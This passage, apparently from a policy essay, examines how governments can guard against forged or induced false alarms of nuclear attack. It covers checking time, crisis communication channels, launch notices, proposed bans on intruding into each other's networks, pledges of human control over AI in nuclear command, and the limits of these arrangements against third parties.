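Extra decision time helps because most forgeries should get less convincing as people check them. Suppose each minute of checking has a 20% chance of exposing a fake. Two minutes would expose it 36% of the time, and ten minutes 89%. A government can gain those minutes with better sensors, by moving leaders sooner or by deciding in advance not to fire until radar has confirmed an attack. It can also take missiles off alert so that nobody can fire them quickly. But if both sides did that, each might rush to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis for fear that the other would finish first.

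Human assessment is most useful when crews can see the raw data. An adversarial example exploits the way a program weighs its inputs, so a person looking at the original measurements may see nothing like a missile. Training and the two minutes or less available for each assessment limit American crews more than the workload, which looks manageable at 6,500 possible events a month, or about nine an hour. A person can also explain away a true warning, as the Pearl Harbor headquarters did in 1941, and raw data won't expose a decoy or a well-made false echo.

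### Telling the other side

Governments can also help each other to recognise a false alarm. After the 1970 talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which they signed in Washington on 30 September 1971. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

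The article fits an induced false alarm well. It covers jamming, false signals and, on a natural reading, computer intrusions, which nobody had in mind in 1971. The side that sends the notice does not have to know who was responsible. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), Moscow wanted joint action against third-party attacks, and the American side proposed reporting interference instead.

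Article 2 of the agreement requires each side to notify the other of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and Article 5 requires each to act in ways that make the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. Both sides use the hotline between their capitals for urgent messages. The agreement has no end date.

There seems to be no public case of either government sending a notice under Article 3. Such notices may stay secret, but governments also have good reasons to be reluctant to send them. A government that reports interference reveals that its warning system may not be working, just when its rival might want to exploit that. It may also see little point in reporting interference that it suspects the rival caused. The text also lets each side judge whether an event is serious enough to require a notice.

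In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up *nuclear risk reduction centres*, the American one in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, explain that staff work around the clock, translate messages immediately and test the line with human contact every two hours. This routine makes a message more believable because the recipients know the channel and have reason to trust that it is authentic. A hoaxer with a mobile phone would find this channel much harder to imitate than a foreign minister's voice.

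The US senators who first proposed such centres, Sam Nunn and John Warner, were worried about nuclear terrorism as well as misunderstandings. Their 1983 plan called for the two sides to keep in close contact during a terrorist incident. But the centres ended up mainly exchanging the notices that treaties require. Since 2013 these have included notices about cyber incidents.

On 11 September 2001, with a military link in the Pentagon down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell Moscow that US forces had gone to a higher alert, adding, "This is not directed at Russia". Such messages can help in the dangerous period after an alarm, when one side's precautions could set off the other's. But the Americans were explaining their own alert, which is easier than persuading a rival to distrust its own sensors. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have reduced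 the risk of misunderstanding, but concede there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

### Launch notices and the centre that never opened

A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Alberque and colleagues reported in May 2026 that these notices were still going out, despite the war in Ukraine. The notices have also outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

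India and Pakistan have a launch-notice agreement, and Russia and China have had one since 2009. The Hague Code of Conduct extends the practice to 145 states, but China, North Korea and Pakistan haven't joined. China has also resisted a formal arrangement with the United States, citing operational secrecy and the intelligence that notices would reveal. But it told the United States and others before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, which Alberque and colleagues see as a possible sign of change.

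Launch notices work well against innocent mistakes like the Norwegian rocket of 1995, provided that they reach the right people. But they can also make a forged attack more convincing, because a launch without a notice becomes more suspicious. If one of 1,000 unexplained launches is a real attack and notices explain 990 of the harmless ones, the chance that any one of the remaining ten is an attack rises from 0.1% to 10%. Notices are still worth having, since they remove far more false alarms than they make convincing, but they need to be paired with a quick way of asking about launches that nobody has announced.

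A joint warning centre would have provided a defence. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share warning data. The centre never opened, which Alberque and colleagues attribute to disputes over missile defence and trust.

Such a centre could be a strong defence against a third party, which would have to deceive both countries' sensors with the same false attack. It would be much weaker against a rival, whose own officers would be in the centre and could lie. Each country would also reveal something about what its sensors can and can't detect. The governments could limit this by sharing only processed reports, but these are less useful for exposing errors in the processing.

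Conventional forces can agree on rules to limit dangerous encounters. The American and Soviet navies had been harassing each other for years when, in May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near the American aircraft carrier *Essex* off Norway. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea bans some kinds of dangerous behaviour and provides for special signals, a direct channel between the navies and a yearly meeting. Rules like these give crews fewer alarming events to interpret and limit how far a rival can probe them, but they don't cover smugglers' balloons or militias' drones.

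### Keeping out of each other's networks

Several analysts have proposed that nuclear powers promise not to break into one another's nuclear command and warning systems. If they kept the promise, a government that found an intrusion would have more reason to suspect a third party. Suppose rivals now account for nine in ten intrusions and a third party for the rest. If the rivals cut theirs by 90%, the third party would account for more than half of those that remained.

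A state that accepted a ban on intruding into nuclear networks would give up intelligence it may consider vital, including early signs that a rival is preparing to attack. It would also have no good way to check that others were complying, since an intruder who only wants to read data and one who plans to falsify it may use the same way in. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites and communications, so the parties would have to agree on which networks count as nuclear, and might have to reveal them. No such ban is in force among the nuclear powers, and its prospects look poor.

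### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out a machine that launches by itself, which removes one target for someone faking an attack, but it does not cover warning software.

France and Britain have gone further, at least in words. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes their policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" should cover a warning system, though a state could satisfy the policy with one officer who watches a screen and accepts what it shows.

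That resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. It also expresses concern that AI's limitations, including its exposure to "exploitation or intrusion", could lead to misleading outputs and the use of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

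A broader resolution on military AI passed at the same meeting by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command back on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, this time naming early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

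A promise of human control would be hard to verify even if every nuclear power made one. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 US–Soviet treaty. Two Soviet types looked the same from outside, but only one was banned, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector could count the officers in a warning centre but couldn't measure how readily they defer to the software. Even describing current practice is difficult. SIPRI (2026) had to rely on technical, media and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States because official policy was so unclear.

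### Does any of this bind a third party?

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on accidents and interference | United States and Russia | Binding on those two |
| Similar accident agreements | France and Russia (1976), Britain and Russia (1977), India and Pakistan (2007) | Binding on each pair |
| 1988 launch notices | United States and Russia | Binding on those two |
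| Hague Code of Conduct | 145 states | Political commitment |
| Statement on human control | United States and China | Political commitment |
| General Assembly resolution of 2025 | 118 states voted for it | Recommendation |

None of these measures forbids a third party from forging an attack. A state that has joined the Hague Code would break its commitment if it launched a decoy missile without notice, but that would hardly deter a state willing to start a nuclear war, and terrorist groups have made no such commitment. Ordinary criminal law applies to hackers and hoaxers where a government is willing to enforce it, but it doesn't help if they work for that government.

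The agreements can still hinder a third party that hasn't agreed to them, because they govern how its two intended victims behave. If Washington and Moscow report interference promptly and each believes the other's reports, a forger has to fool a sensor and also keep the two governments from discovering the deception when they talk. The gaps are therefore most serious between countries that are least used to talking to each other. The United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, but they have neither a formal agreement on launch notices nor an equivalent of Article 3.
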